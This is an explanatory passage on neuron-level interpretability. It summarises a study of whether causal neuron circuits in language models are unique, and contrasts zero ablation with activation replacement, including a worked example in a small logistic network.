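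Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the neurons' activities with those from the simpler question of who the main character is switched the models from the correct answer, Scar, to Simba. Across three models and a range of similar questions, the full group switched the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer.

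Yavuz also found that the measured effect of neurons can depend on the intervention. In another task, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activities with their activities on other questions also had almost no effect. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question.

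In logistic networks, setting a unit to zero can have different effects in equivalent networks. At x = 1, setting the first unit of the shared example to zero lowers the output from 1.65 to 0.9. If we first flip that unit's signs and add 1 to the output bias, setting it to zero raises the output to 1.9. Replacing the unit's activity with its activity at x = −1 gives 1.15 in both networks, because the 1 added to the output bias still cancels the constant introduced by the flip.
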